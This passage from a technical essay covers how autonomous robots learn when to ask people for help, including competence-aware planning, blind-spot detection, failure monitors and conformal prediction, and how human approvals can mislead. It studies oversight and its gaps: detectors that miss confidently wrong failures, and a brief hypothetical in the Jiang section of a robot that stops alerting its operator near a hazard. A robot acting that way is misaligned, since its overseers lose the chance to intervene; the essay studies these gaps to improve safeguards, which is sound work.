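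Prejudice could enter in the same way. If a supervisor stops a delivery robot more often in a neighbourhood they distrust, location will predict the overrides and the algorithm will add it as a feature. Designers can leave such features off the list, but others that correlate with them may reproduce the pattern. Designers could also require a person to approve each new feature, since Basich and colleagues designed the validation step to accept further requirements.

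Another option is to ask people for their reasons. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), a robot that loses confidence in its known features asks a person to teach it a new one. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses a related problem. When people show a robot arm how to carry a cup past a laptop and their distance from the laptop varies, they may not care about the distance or may not have been paying attention to it. The robot names the feature it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations. In simulation and in a study with a physical arm, the robot learned people's preferences more accurately from these targeted questions than from random questions or passive observation.

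Asking people why they overrode the system takes up their time, which refinement was designed to avoid. But a list of overrides doesn't show the reasons for them, and an answer like "the car behind was honking" can help the designers tell overrides made under pressure from those made because of danger.

### What refinement leaves unchanged

The algorithm updates only the robot's model of the human, so it still relies on an accurate $T$ and on a human who stops the robot from attempting anything it cannot do. After the robot in the opening example adds door type, it predicts approval for push doors and refusal for pull doors, but $T$ still gives both the same chance of opening. This does no harm as long as the human refuses every pull door. If the human approves one by mistake, the robot will expect it to open.

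The planner also may not know how a new feature changes over time. The weather and the vehicle behind stay fixed throughout the overtaking task but can change during the navigation task, and Basich and colleagues deliberately left those changes out of the car's model. The car can respond to snow once it starts, but it cannot plan a route around the chance of snow later in the trip.

Basich and colleagues suggest using the algorithm as a diagnostic tool when the assumptions about $T$ and the human fail. It would identify a feature that the model lacks, and engineers could then correct the transition probabilities and costs in a software update.

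## What the robot should do in situations it has never met

A competence-aware system (CAS) can meet something new in three ways. It may enter a state that is in its model but that it has never visited, such as a crosswalk on the far side of campus. It may face a situation that no state in its model describes, such as a detour onto a road missing from its map. Or it may mistake a new situation for a familiar one, as when a robot that cannot sense ice rolls onto a frozen sidewalk.

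The system's rules cover only the unvisited crosswalk. The planner already has costs and transition probabilities for it, and designers have supplied a default feedback estimate and a list of permitted levels. If every level except unsupervised is permitted and the robot initially estimates a 1/2 chance of approval, asking has the lowest cost, 9.5, under the costs in the single-action example. With the lower override cost from the Amherst navigation experiment, supervision has the lowest cost, 7. If the designers had also permitted unsupervised action, the planner would choose it, so the default estimate doesn't make the robot cautious unless the starting permissions already do.

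The robot has no instructions for the missing road, because its policy assigns an action and a level of autonomy only to states on a finite list. The feedback and autonomy profiles cover the same list. State space refinement can split a listed state in two, but it cannot add a road. Engineers have to write a separate fallback, and Basich and colleagues treat recognising failures and recovering from them as research areas outside their own. Without a fallback, the software might match the car's position to the nearest listed road, and the car would then follow the rules for the wrong road.

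The icy sidewalk is the most dangerous case because nothing about it makes the robot cautious. The robot applies the labels and permissions it collected on dry pavement, so every uneventful trip in summer makes it more confident on ice.

### How far to carry a lesson

When a robot enters a new place, it can use labels from similar places instead of the default estimate. Designers have to decide what counts as similar. In 2020, Basich and colleagues put no special limit on their delivery robot, because it had to apply what it had learned to places it rarely visited. A wrong guess at a door also did little harm, because at first the robot had to ask for help or hand over control there. But grouping doors by colour alone would have failed, because the same colour meant different things in different buildings.

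Approvals the overtaking car received with oncoming traffic at one distance did not count at another distance, and neither did changes to the car's permissions.

Suppose a car edges out under supervision with an oncoming vehicle at one of four distances. The driver always overrides the car at the shortest distance, which comes up in 2 per cent of attempts, and never at the other three. The car may ask for permission to edge out unsupervised once the predicted chance of an override is below 0.05, the limit in the 2022 overtaking simulation. Under the counting rule, that takes 19 attempts without an override.

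| | Separate records for each distance | One pooled record |
|---|---|---|
| Clean attempts needed | 57 (19 at each longer distance) | 19 |
| Permission requests | 3 | 1 |
| Shortest distance | Never qualifies | Qualifies with the rest |

Pooling saves the driver two requests and 38 supervised attempts. But there is a 68 per cent chance that none of the first 19 attempts is at the shortest distance. In that case, the driver would be permitting a manoeuvre they have never watched and would have stopped.

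More data does not solve the problem. One override in the pooled record delays the request only until the car has made 39 attempts in total. In the long run, the pooled override rate settles at 2 per cent, which is still below the limit. Once the car edges out unsupervised, there may be nobody to override it.

Instead of keeping separate records, designers could apply each approval to longer distances but not to shorter ones. A driver who accepts edging with a vehicle close by will probably accept it with the vehicle farther away, but the reverse doesn't follow. Nineteen clean attempts at the second-shortest distance would then cover all three safe distances, while the shortest would still need its own evidence. Designers could also apply objections more widely than approvals, though this would lead to some unnecessary requests.

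A robot can also group situations by what goes wrong in them. Rabiee, Basich and colleagues (2022), in *Competence-Aware Path Planning Via Introspective Perception*, note that existing planners either need engineers to list the known sources of failure or rely on failure statistics for particular states and locations. Those statistics don't help in a corridor the robot has never entered. Their approach predicts failures from errors in the robot's perception, so engineers don't have to list the causes in advance. For example, if shiny floors confuse a robot's sensors in one building, it can expect similar trouble on a shiny floor in another.

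### Blind spots

All of these rules assume that the robot can tell the relevant situations apart. In *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018) studied what happens when it cannot. Their example is a car trained in a simulator that contains no emergency vehicles. On a real road, the car keeps driving when an ambulance approaches because it represents a road with an ambulance and a road without one as the same state, and more training in the simulator wouldn't change that.

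They define a *blind spot* as a state $s$, in the robot's description, for which the robot's chosen action $\pi(s)$ is unacceptable in at least one real situation:

$$B(s) = 1 \quad \text{if some real situation } r \text{ that maps to } s \text{ has } A(r, \pi(s)) = 1$$

Here $A$ is the judgement of a person or other expert who sees the full situation, with 1 for "unacceptable" and 0 for "acceptable". By this definition, one accurate objection is enough to prove that a state is a blind spot, so approvals can't rule that out, however many there are.

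A CAS, by contrast, averages the same labels. Suppose an ambulance is present on one trip in 200. There is a 61 per cent chance that 100 trips include no ambulance. After 100 trips without an override, the counting rule puts the chance of an override at about 1 per cent. If one of the trips does include an ambulance and the driver takes over, the estimate is only about 2 per cent. The robot will not use refinement to investigate, since it can predict "no override" with 98 per cent confidence.

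Ramakrishnan and colleagues instead train a program to recognise likely blind spots:

1. An expert either corrects the robot as it acts or demonstrates the task. Each observation becomes a label on the state as the robot sees it.
2. An algorithm estimates how noisy the labels are and combines them into one verdict for each state, with a degree of confidence.
3. A random forest learns to predict these verdicts for states the robot has not visited. Blind spots are rare, so the researchers give extra copies of them to the forest, then adjust its cutoff on held-out data so that it doesn't flag too many states.
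4. When the forest flags a state, the robot asks the expert what to do.

The third step works only if blind spots are linked to features the robot does have. A car may have no feature for "ambulance", but it may still record a vehicle's size and colour.

The researchers tested the method on two simple video games with simulated experts. In their version of *FlappyBird*, the player must fly low near copper pipes and high near steel ones, but cannot distinguish the metals. These are the results with a lenient expert, who objected only to the costlier mistakes:

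| When the player asks for help | Average reward | Share of moves with a request |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 12.7 | 100% |
| Blind spots learned from corrections | −125.4 | 14% |
| Learned from demonstrations, counting every difference from the expert | −186.5 | 23% |
| Learned from demonstrations, with harmless differences removed | −373.5 | 5% |
| Never | −316.2 | 0% |

A learner trained on corrections closed about 58 per cent of the performance gap between never asking and always asking, and it asked for help on one move in seven. Demonstrations did worse because a good player avoids danger, so the learner gets no labels for the situations its own behaviour leads to. With harmless differences removed, the learner trained on demonstrations did worse than a player that never asked. These results favour the kind of feedback a CAS collects, since overrides correct the robot's own behaviour.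 The remaining loss is large, though, even though these experts made no mistakes in judging what they saw.

Refinement uses such feedback to add the missing feature to the planner's description, if the sensors supply it, while blind-spot learning leaves the description unchanged and uses the feedback to identify situations where the robot should get help. Basich and colleagues make this distinction when they compare their method with a later paper from the same group. The two approaches could be combined, with the robot asking for help until it has found the feature.

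Black ice is harder to handle than the ambulance because the robot may have no feature linked to it. A person can still protect the robot by forbidding unsupervised travel on the stretch of sidewalk where it forms. The planner can apply this restriction without any information about ice. A restriction is also safer than relying on overrides, because it applies however rarely the sidewalk freezes. If the sidewalk freezes one day in twenty and the person intervenes only on those days, the override rate settles at 5 per cent, well below the 15 per cent limit that let the Amherst car drive unsupervised.

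But the person can base the restriction only on conditions the robot can detect. If the robot has a thermometer, the rule can apply only on freezing days. If not, it must apply all year, and the robot will need help on that sidewalk even in July. The person must also know that the sidewalk freezes.

### When the robot is unsure where it stands

A robot with imperfect sensors may not know which of several possible states it is in. Planners represent this uncertainty as a *belief*, a list of the possible states and their probabilities. A problem is *partially observable* when the planner must work with beliefs.

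Basich and colleagues name two obstacles to using a CAS for such problems. One is defining competence for a belief. Suppose a car estimates a 90 per cent chance that the oncoming lane is clear and a 10 per cent chance that a vehicle is coming. The driver can see which is true and always responds correctly. The costs below are the same as in the single-action example, plus a cost of 500 for a collision.

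| Level | Lane clear | Vehicle coming | Expected cost under the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Verified | 3 | 16 | 4.3 |
| Supervised | 2 | 32 | 5 |
| Unsupervised | 1 | 501 | 51 |

The best level of autonomy is unsupervised operation if the lane is clear and human control if a vehicle is coming. Under the car's belief about the lane, the best level is to ask first, even though that is not the best level in either state. A designer therefore cannot assign a belief the competence of its most likely state, which here would send the car out alone with a one in ten chance of a collision. Minimising expected cost gives the best level for a belief, but it requires knowing how the driver would respond in each state, and there are infinitely many possible beliefs.

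The other obstacle is deciding what a signal refers to. When the driver overrides, the car has to decide whether to record the override under "clear" or "vehicle coming". If the driver overrides 2 per cent of the time when the lane is clear and always when a vehicle is coming, then by Bayes' rule an override raises the probability of a vehicle from 10 to 85 per cent. The car could record the override as 85 per cent "vehicle coming" and 15 per cent "clear". But the calculation uses the driver's override rates, which are what the car is trying to learn.

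In 2022, Basich and colleagues suggested defining competence over observations instead of states. If a truck blocked a car's view, the observation "view blocked" would have its own competence level, whatever was behind the truck. This is easy to learn, but it treats a car that saw an empty road two seconds ago the same as one that has seen nothing. A year later, *An Introspective Approach for Competence-Aware Autonomy* extended the model to partially observable settings.

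No such extension can handle a danger missing from the list of states. The probabilities in a robot's belief add up to 100 per cent across the states its designers thought of, so a robot without a state for ice gives ice a probability of zero.

### Detecting the unfamiliar

A detector can check for trouble using information that the planner's description leaves out. The ambulance may appear in the camera image even if it is missing from the planner's states. Much recent work on such detectors concerns *vision-language-action models*, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction directly into robot movements. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) argues that robots in the real world will inevitably meet *out-of-distribution* situations, which are unlike their training data, and so need monitors that give early warning of failure.

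*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes unfamiliarity from failure. A robot arm may cope well with a new tablecloth, or fail at a task whose setting looks normal. The detector therefore uses two signals. One measures how far the network's internal activity is from its activity on the training data. The other compares successive plans. The network predicts several movements ahead, and if each new plan keeps contradicting the last, the robot is probably failing. Either signal alone can trigger an alarm.

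Seligmann and colleagues tested the combined detector on six real tasks with two different models, using about 80 attempts for each pairing of task and model. A detector's *recall* is the share of failures it catches, and its *precision* is the share of its alarms that precede a real failure. Lowering the alarm threshold usually improves recall and worsens precision, so they report the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is a perfect score. The combined detector scored between 0.86 and 1.00 with one model and between 0.63 and 0.96 with the other. On a block-handling task where it scored 0.86, a rival method with no useful signal scored 0.35. The combined detector added 1 to 2 per cent to the computing time. Seligmann and colleagues warn that it can miss failures in which the robot is consistently and confidently wrong, for example when it stops or ignores its instruction. They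 give no safety guarantee.

A failure detector can become unreliable when conditions change. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) studied SAFE, an earlier detector that uses a model's internal activity to estimate the risk of failure at each moment. SAFE's alarm threshold is set from past successful attempts, and any statistical guarantee depends on new attempts resembling those. The researchers tested SAFE on a real robot arm with new objects, new tasks, clutter and changed lighting. In their improved version, they also used attempts with altered scenes and reworded instructions to train the detector and set the threshold. They report the F1 score averaged over nine alarm settings. This score combines precision and recall and ranges from 0 to 1.

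| Detector | F1, first model | F1, second model |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict failure | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| SAFE | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| SAFECAST | 0.54 | 0.81 |

With the first model, both detectors scored below a rule that sounds the alarm every time. This is partly because F1 does not count correct silence during a success, and most attempts failed (the constant alarm's score of 0.73 implies about 58 per cent). The average also includes poorly chosen thresholds. Still, SAFE scored far lower with the first model than with the second, so designers cannot assume that a detector that works for one model will work for another. The remedy also requires designers to guess what kinds of change to expect, so it only partly avoids the problem of having to list conditions in advance.

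The simplest way for a CAS to use a detector is to suspend unsupervised autonomy while the alarm lasts. In an invented example, one action in 1,000 would end in a failure costing 500. The detector catches 60 per cent of failures and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of other actions. After an alarm, the robot asks a person who always answers correctly. In the single-action example, each failure caught saves 485 and each false alarm adds 2. Over 1,000 actions, the detector saves about 291 and adds about 100, so it is worth having. However, the person answers more than 80 needless requests for each useful one, and a real person might stop reading them carefully.

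The robot should treat an approval given during an alarm as permission for that one action only. This is safer than adding "alarm" to the state as a feature and letting the robot learn how its human responds, because a flooded road and a street parade would then be the same state, and approvals given at parades would count towards letting the robot drive into floods.

An alarm might also lead a supervisor to give the robot more autonomy. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* notes that unplanned events can make a mission easier as well as harder.

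### What to do after an alarm

The robot can stop, ask for help, slow down or retreat. Basich and colleagues give the example of a space rover that stops when a wheel meets unexpected resistance and waits for a new plan from its command centre. This is a good response when nothing is about to hit the rover.

While an overtaking car is still behind the truck, it can stay there and ask the driver, and a false alarm wastes only a little time. Once the car is halfway into the oncoming lane, each option is worse. Stopping leaves it in the path of oncoming traffic, and asking takes seconds it may not have. Slowing down makes a collision less severe but keeps the car in the lane longer. It can pull back behind the truck only until the vehicle behind fills the gap. A driverless taxi that stops in a junction whenever it is unsure has a similar problem and may also block an ambulance.

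An alarm is therefore most useful before the robot commits to a maneuver. In the tests by Seligmann and colleagues, the signal based on internal activity tended to come earlier but was less accurate than the one based on contradictory plans. A designer could let the early signal keep the car behind the truck, where a false alarm does little harm, and require stronger evidence before the car abandons a pass it has begun. The car also needs a fallback before it pulls out, either a gap it can return to or a driver who is already watching the road.

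## Learning when to ask for help without fixed autonomy levels

A CAS needs a list of states, a set of autonomy levels and a record of what its human permits. Many robots have none of these. A robot arm that folds shirts works from camera images, and nobody could list every shape a crumpled shirt can take. Its builder still has to decide when a person should get involved, and can choose among several methods.

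| Method | When a person gets involved | Data the builder needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from corrections | A person sees a mistake, or a novelty or risk score passes a limit | Recorded corrections | The person must watch constantly, or the score misses the mistake |
| Conformal prediction | The robot cannot narrow its options to one | Labelled cases that resemble future ones | New cases differ from the labelled ones |
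| Detecting irreversible states | The robot judges that it is stuck | Labels for states it can and cannot recover from | The request comes too late |
| Learned help requests | Asking has a higher predicted value than carrying on | Past missions, with the results of each intervention | The robot stays silent when it expects poor help |

### Learning from corrections

In *imitation learning*, a neural network learns to copy what people do. Small errors can take the robot into situations the demonstrations did not cover, where it makes larger errors. DAgger, a method from 2011, addresses this by recording what an expert would do in the situations the robot reaches and adding those actions to the training data.

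Later versions differ in who decides when the expert takes over. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) calls a method *human-gated* if the expert may step in at any time and *robot-gated* if the robot hands over control. HG-DAgger (2019) is human-gated, so somebody has to watch every attempt. EnsembleDAgger (2019) hands over control when several networks trained for the same task predict conflicting actions. ThriftyDAgger (2021) does so when a situation looks novel or risky, and keeps the number of interventions within a set limit.

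Unlike an override in a CAS, a correction here trains the network to copy the person's movement, so the robot may not need help next time.

Robot makers now use corrections on a large scale. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at Physical Intelligence trained a vision-language-action model to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble boxes. The robot attempts a task many times, and an operator takes over in some attempts. A second network estimates how far each moment is from success, and the program uses these estimates to label actions as good or bad. It labels every human correction as good, which assumes that operators always correct well.

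For box assembly, the researchers ran two rounds, each with 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with interventions. Boxes completed per hour fell after the first round, then rose to about twice the original rate after the second. Amin and colleagues warn that a person taking over disrupts the task, that even experts correct inconsistently, and that corrections do little for subtle qualities such as speed. In a separate test without corrections, they taught the robot to fold a shirt with its collar facing up, and it succeeded 97 per cent of the time after two rounds of 600 attempts.

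Two projects from 2026 rely even more on the robots' own experience. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, trained a single model on 16 two-armed robots, using both autonomous attempts and optional human interventions. Its average success rate over eight tasks, which included making tea and restocking shelves, reached 95 per cent. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) argues that corrections cannot keep pace with a growing fleet, because operators must stay available to watch and take over. In its experiments, people corrected the robots only during an initial stage. After that, up to 96 robots learned from their own attempts:

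1. When an attempt fails, the program takes up to three seconds of observations from just before the end.
2. It searches the fleet's successful attempts for similar moments.
3. It trains the shared network more often on what the successful robots did there.

Success at packaging phones rose from 79.2 to 98.3 per cent, but people still had to mark each attempt as a success or a failure and reset the workspace. This kind of training also doesn't teach the robot when to ask for help. A 98.3 per cent success rate means two failures in 120 attempts, but it doesn't show which attempts a person should watch.

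Robot-gated methods try to predict when the robot needs help. In *AutoIntervene* (2026), the software scores how well the camera view and proposed movements match what the robot has learned. It hands control to an operator when the scores fail a calibrated test and takes control back when the robot's proposals pass again. While the robot is in control, the operator's input arms move in step with the robot's arms, so they are already aligned at the handover. The software then trains the robot on the recorded interventions.

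A handover is useful only if the warning comes early enough. *LM-X* (2026) tested an alarm that responds to sudden rises in a robot's uncertainty. Over seven real tasks, it gave an average of 1.54 seconds' warning before a failure, at a setting that also raised false alarms in 10 per cent of successful attempts. That may be enough for an operator whose hands are already on the controls, but probably not for one who is looking after another robot.

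### Help requests with a statistical guarantee

An overconfident robot will ask for help too rarely if it relies on its own confidence to decide when to ask. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) addressed this with KnowNo, a planner for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. If someone asks the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there are two on the counter, a language model proposes possible next steps and gives each a confidence. KnowNo then uses *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that selects a set of options with a chosen probability of containing the right one.

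Here is an invented example with a target of 80 per cent:

1. The builder collects nine cases in which the right option is known.
2. Each case gets a score of 1 minus the model's confidence in the right option. In order, the scores are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90.
3. With $N$ cases and an allowed error rate of $\epsilon$, the builder takes the score in position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. Here that is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth score is 0.70.
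4. In a new case, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 1 − 0.70 = 0.30.

If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, both stay in the set and the robot asks which one the person means. If it gives them 0.85 and 0.10, only the plastic bowl remains and the robot goes ahead.

The guarantee follows from how the scores rank. If the new case comes from the same source as the other nine, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. In eight of those places, the score is no higher than the cutoff, so the right option stays in the set. This holds even when the model's confidence estimates are poor, but the robot then asks for help more often. When Ren and colleagues replaced their language model with GPT-3.5, which favoured certain answer letters, the share of kitchen cases needing help rose from 67 to 86 per cent.

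Nine cases would be too few in practice, because an unlucky selection could give a bad cutoff. Ren and colleagues used 400 and adjusted the cutoff so that the guarantee would hold for 99 per cent of such selections. Labelling took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones. For longer tasks, each whole sequence counted as one case, scored by the step where the model was least confident in the right answer.

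In the kitchen tests with a real robot, the target was 85 per cent. The robot chose a correct plan 87 per cent of the time but completed only 76 per cent of the tasks, because it sometimes failed to carry out the right plan. Without help, it completed 51 per cent. The guarantee for task completion assumes that the robot can perform every step it chooses and that the person answers correctly.

It also assumes that new cases resemble the calibration cases. A cutoff set in an office kitchen may not work in a restaurant. Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is only an average over all cases. If one instruction in twenty involved a metal bowl, the robot could put the bowl in the microwave every time and still meet a target of 85 per cent. A builder who cares most about rare dangers would have to calibrate for them separately.

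*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops the assumption that the robot can carry out every plan. The robot arm generates ten possible movements, predicts the result of each and describes the results in words. A second model compares the descriptions with the instruction, and "none of the above" is one of its options. After calibration, the robot acts if one movement remains and asks a question if several options remain. If only "none of the above" remains, it requests a physical correction and learns from it. The researchers then recalibrate, because the corrected robot behaves differently.

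They measured the share of steps that required human intervention:

| Task | Yuan and colleagues' method | HG-DAgger | EnsembleDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a cup | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| Inserting a block | 5% | 6% | 26% |
| Simulated nut and peg | 5.8% | 20% | 27% |

EnsembleDAgger did badly partly because disagreement about which movement to make doesn't always mean the robot needs help, since there are many good ways to grasp a cup. For the block, the new method had only a small advantage over HG-DAgger. The measure favours the new method by counting a question as a single step, but it leaves out the time a person using HG-DAgger spends watching the robot.

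People can also change what they want after calibration. Zhao and colleagues handle this by putting a margin around each predicted movement and adjusting it whenever the expert gives feedback:

$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \frac{\gamma}{p}\,(\text{err} - \alpha)$$

Here $q$ is the margin, $\gamma$ the step size, $\alpha$ the allowed error rate and $p$ the chance of getting feedback at that moment. The error, err, is 1 if the expert's movement falls outside the margin and 0 otherwise. Suppose $\gamma$ is 1 mm, $\alpha$ is 0.1 and feedback always arrives. Each miss widens the margin by 0.9 mm and each hit narrows it by 0.1 mm, so the margin settles where one movement in ten is a miss. If feedback arrives only a tenth of the time, each adjustment is ten times larger.

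The robot asks for help when the margin is wide. In one test, an expert who had taught a robot arm to wipe in a straight line switched to a zigzag. The robot asked for more help than it did under EnsembleDAgger and learned the new motion faster. However, the guaranteed error rate holds only over the long run, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that real deployments are finite.

### Asking before it is too late

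A robot arm that pushes a mug off the table cannot pick it up again. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) introduces PAINT, a method for robots that learn by trial and error where such *irreversible* states exist. PAINT trains a classifier to estimate the probability that the robot can still recover, and the robot asks for help when the estimate falls below 50 per cent.

The classifier needs a person to label some states, but not all of them. In a recording, every state before the first irreversible one is reversible and every state after it is irreversible, so the program can find the change by asking about the middle state, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. For a recording of 1,000 steps, about ten labels are enough. In a simulated maze, PAINT needed about 3,260 labels for 200,000 steps. It asked for 80 resets while learning to move a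 mug and 124 while learning to insert a peg, or about one every 25,000 steps.

PAINT, however, asks for help only once the robot judges that it is already stuck, not before an irreversible step. To keep the robot away from such states, the program gives them a lower reward than any other outcome, but the robot has to enter some of them to learn which they are. That was acceptable in simulation, where Xie and colleagues ran all their tests, and would be acceptable for a robot that drops plastic mugs, but not for a car that drives into the oncoming lane. Xie and colleagues also warn that if irreversible states first appear late in training, the classifier may mistake a stuck robot for a free one and delay the request.

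To ask in time, a robot must estimate the risk of its next action, and the limit should depend on the stakes. In the single-action example used earlier, acting alone costs 1, and a collision adds 500. Asking costs 3 if the action is safe and 16 if a person correctly refuses it and takes over. If $p$ is the chance of a collision, the robot should ask when

$$1 + 500p > 3 + 13p$$

which means whenever $p$ is above about 0.4 per cent. A robot that waited until the chance was 50 per cent would take enormous risks. Few classifiers can reliably distinguish a risk of 0.4 per cent from one of 0.1 per cent, so a builder may do better to name the dangerous step in advance, as Basich and colleagues did with the overtaking car's move out of its lane.

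### Predicting whether help will work

These methods mostly assume that help is useful when it comes. Jiang, Paris and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, dropped this assumption in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026). Their robot explores difficult terrain while supervised by a remote operator, who can place a *waypoint*, a spot on the map for the robot to drive to. At each moment, the robot either carries on or sends an alert.

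A neural network makes this choice using the robot's recent movement, the area explored, the time since the last alert and a local map of obstacles. It estimates the long-term value of each option, and the robot takes the one with the higher estimate. It also makes separate predictions, from 0 to 1, of how much progress the robot will make alone and how much will follow if the human intervenes. Learning to make these predictions forces the network to pick up information that improves its value estimates, but the predictions don't trigger alerts directly.

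Helpfulness here refers to the results of a person's help, whereas other researchers have measured willingness to help. In *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025), a robot's estimate of a person's willingness to help fell to 5 per cent after two refusals. It rose to 80 per cent after the robot explained that it could not use scissors and the person agreed to the next two requests. But a novice may agree to every request and still send the robot into a dead end. A measure of willingness would not account for this, nor would a CAS whose designers assumed, as they usually do, that a person in control can complete any action.

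#### Training and baselines

Jiang and colleagues trained the network on records of 134 simulated missions, cut into more than 99,000 short sequences. To vary the human input, they built models of novice and expert operators from an earlier study of 27 people. The robot earned 1 point whenever the explored area grew and lost 1 otherwise. If an alert led to an intervention and then to progress, it earned

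$$1 + \frac{10}{1 + e^{-\Delta}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the area gained. This gives about 8.3 points for a gain of 1, 10.9 for a gain of 5 and never more than 11, so the network has little reason to distinguish good help from excellent help. The formula also credits the human with progress that the robot might have made anyway. Jiang and colleagues checked for this by replaying 40 situations with and without an intervention. The robot explored an average of 7.7 square metres more with one.

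They compared the learned policy with three simpler rules:

- The *threshold rule* sends an alert if the robot moves less than 4 cm in 12 seconds or explores nothing new in 10.
- The *score rule* uses the two predictions directly. It sends an alert if predicted progress is below 0.2 and predicted helpfulness is above 0.2.
- *LinUCB*, a standard learning method, estimates the immediate reward of each option without planning ahead.

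#### Results in simulation

The test used new maps and 100 simulated missions, half with novice operators and half with experts. "Recovery" is the time from an alert until the robot is exploring effectively again.

| Operator | Rule | Area explored (m²) | Recovery (s) | Area per alert (m²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Threshold | 199.0 | 70.5 | 8.3 |
| | Score | 218.6 | 43.8 | 14.6 |
| | LinUCB | 224.3 | 38.7 | 16.8 |
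| | Learned policy | 232.0 | 29.1 | 21.1 |
| Novice | Threshold | 189.7 | 100.6 | 4.7 |
| | Score | 205.4 | 63.5 | 10.8 |
| | LinUCB | 205.8 | 56.7 | 13.2 |
| | Learned policy | 217.0 | 41.2 | 16.7 |

The learned policy explored 17 per cent more than the threshold rule with experts and 14 per cent more with novices. It explored only 3 per cent more than LinUCB, another learned policy, with experts and 5 per cent more with novices, which suggests that replacing the fixed rule with almost any learned one would have produced much of the gain.

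The two predictions mattered most with novices. Without them, the learned policy explored 198.6 square metres, less than either LinUCB or the score rule. Adding only the prediction of the robot's own progress raised this to 215.9, and adding only the prediction of helpfulness raised it to 203.8. With experts, the helpfulness prediction was slightly more useful than the progress prediction.

#### Results with a real robot

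Twenty people, mostly novices, then supervised a four-legged Spot robot outdoors. Each completed three 10-minute sessions in random order: one without alerts, one with the threshold rule and one with the learned policy. They also had to check the labels on objects the robot had detected, so they could not watch it all the time.

| | No alerts | Threshold | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
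| Number of alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Recovery (s) | – | 14.0 | 11.0 |

With the learned policy, the robot explored 14 per cent more than with the threshold rule, sent fewer alerts and reduced people's workload. The differences in recovery time, trust and the perceived usefulness of the alerts were not statistically significant. Jiang and colleagues suggest that people understood the threshold alerts more easily because the robot had visibly stopped when it sent them.

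This is good evidence that the policy works outside the simulator with novices. The evidence that it helps experts comes only from simulation, where every operator responded immediately. The outdoor study also left out LinUCB and the score rule, so it cannot show whether the policy's added complexity is justified on a real robot.

The policy sent more alerts when it predicted that the human would be helpful. This saves time in exploration but would be dangerous in traffic. A robot that had learned to predict little help from its operator might not alert them as it approached a hazard, although even a clumsy operator could tell it to stop.

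### Choosing a method

Neither Yuan and colleagues nor Jiang and colleagues tested their method against a competence-aware planner, so a builder has to choose based on what each method requires and allows.

The clearest loss without levels is a record of what the robot may do on its own. The owner of a CAS can look up whether a car may edge past a truck unsupervised, and can forbid it. In the other methods, the limits on independent action are spread across a network's weights and a few numerical cutoffs. An operator can correct a robot arm a hundred times and still be unable to make it ask first whenever it handles a knife. A builder can add such a rule separately, but a list of those rules is a simple autonomy profile. Level-safety restricts the robot to risks the human has agreed to, while conformal prediction only controls how often it is wrong.

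In return, the robot can get better at its job. A CAS can learn that a driver dislikes how it edges out, but it never learns to edge out more smoothly. Networks trained on camera images also don't need designers to list the features that matter, although they may still learn to rely on irrelevant ones. Robots in a fleet can share what they learn about a task, as the 96 robots did, whereas competence in a CAS depends on a particular person's reactions.

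A builder could combine the two by treating a trained skill, such as "pack the phone", as one action in a CAS and letting the planner choose the level of supervision. However, the old feedback no longer fits after each round of training, a problem Basich described for modified robots. Suppose that a supervisor overrode 20 of the first 100 attempts, and that retraining reduces the true rate to 2 per cent. If overrides then come at exactly that rate, the counting rule's estimate takes about 530 more attempts to fall below 5 per cent, or about 30 if the builder discards the old labels. The robot should make these attempts under supervision, because retraining can also make a skill worse.

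Learning from corrections is the natural choice for folding laundry or packing boxes, where most mistakes have minor consequences and the movements are hard to describe. Conformal prediction suits a household robot that gets vague instructions, if somebody can label a few hundred typical cases. Jiang and colleagues' approach fits a remote operator with other work to do and a robot that loses only time when it gets stuck. The explicit permissions of a CAS are worth writing down for driving on public roads, where the manoeuvres are few and known, the law sets limits, and mistakes can kill.

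## How far a human's approval shows that the robot is competent

A competence-aware system (CAS) learns what a person permits the robot to do, which reflects the robot's technical ability only if that person judges ability well. The planner can predict a supervisor's decisions just as easily when they are mistaken. But the argument that the system is safe depends on good judgement, because Basich and colleagues rely on the human to stop the robot from attempting anything it cannot do.

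### Why approvals and objections can mislead

People can give the wrong signal for several reasons, and each affects the robot differently.

| Cause | Example | Effect on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Too little trust | A nervous driver interrupts safe overtaking | It keeps using help it doesn't need |
| Too much trust | After a good week, a driver assumes the car has checked the road | It gains permissions beyond its ability |
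| Habit | An owner says yes because the last thirty requests were fine | It counts an approval that nobody thought about |
| Fatigue | An operator near the end of a shift stops reading requests | Its approval rate rises although it has not improved |
| Missing information | Neither the driver nor the car can detect the ice | It collects the same mistaken approval every time |
| Objections unrelated to success | A driver takes over because the car behind is honking | It gives up a manoeuvre it performs well |

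A rest can cure fatigue but not habit, and neither a rest nor closer attention will reveal ice that nobody can see.

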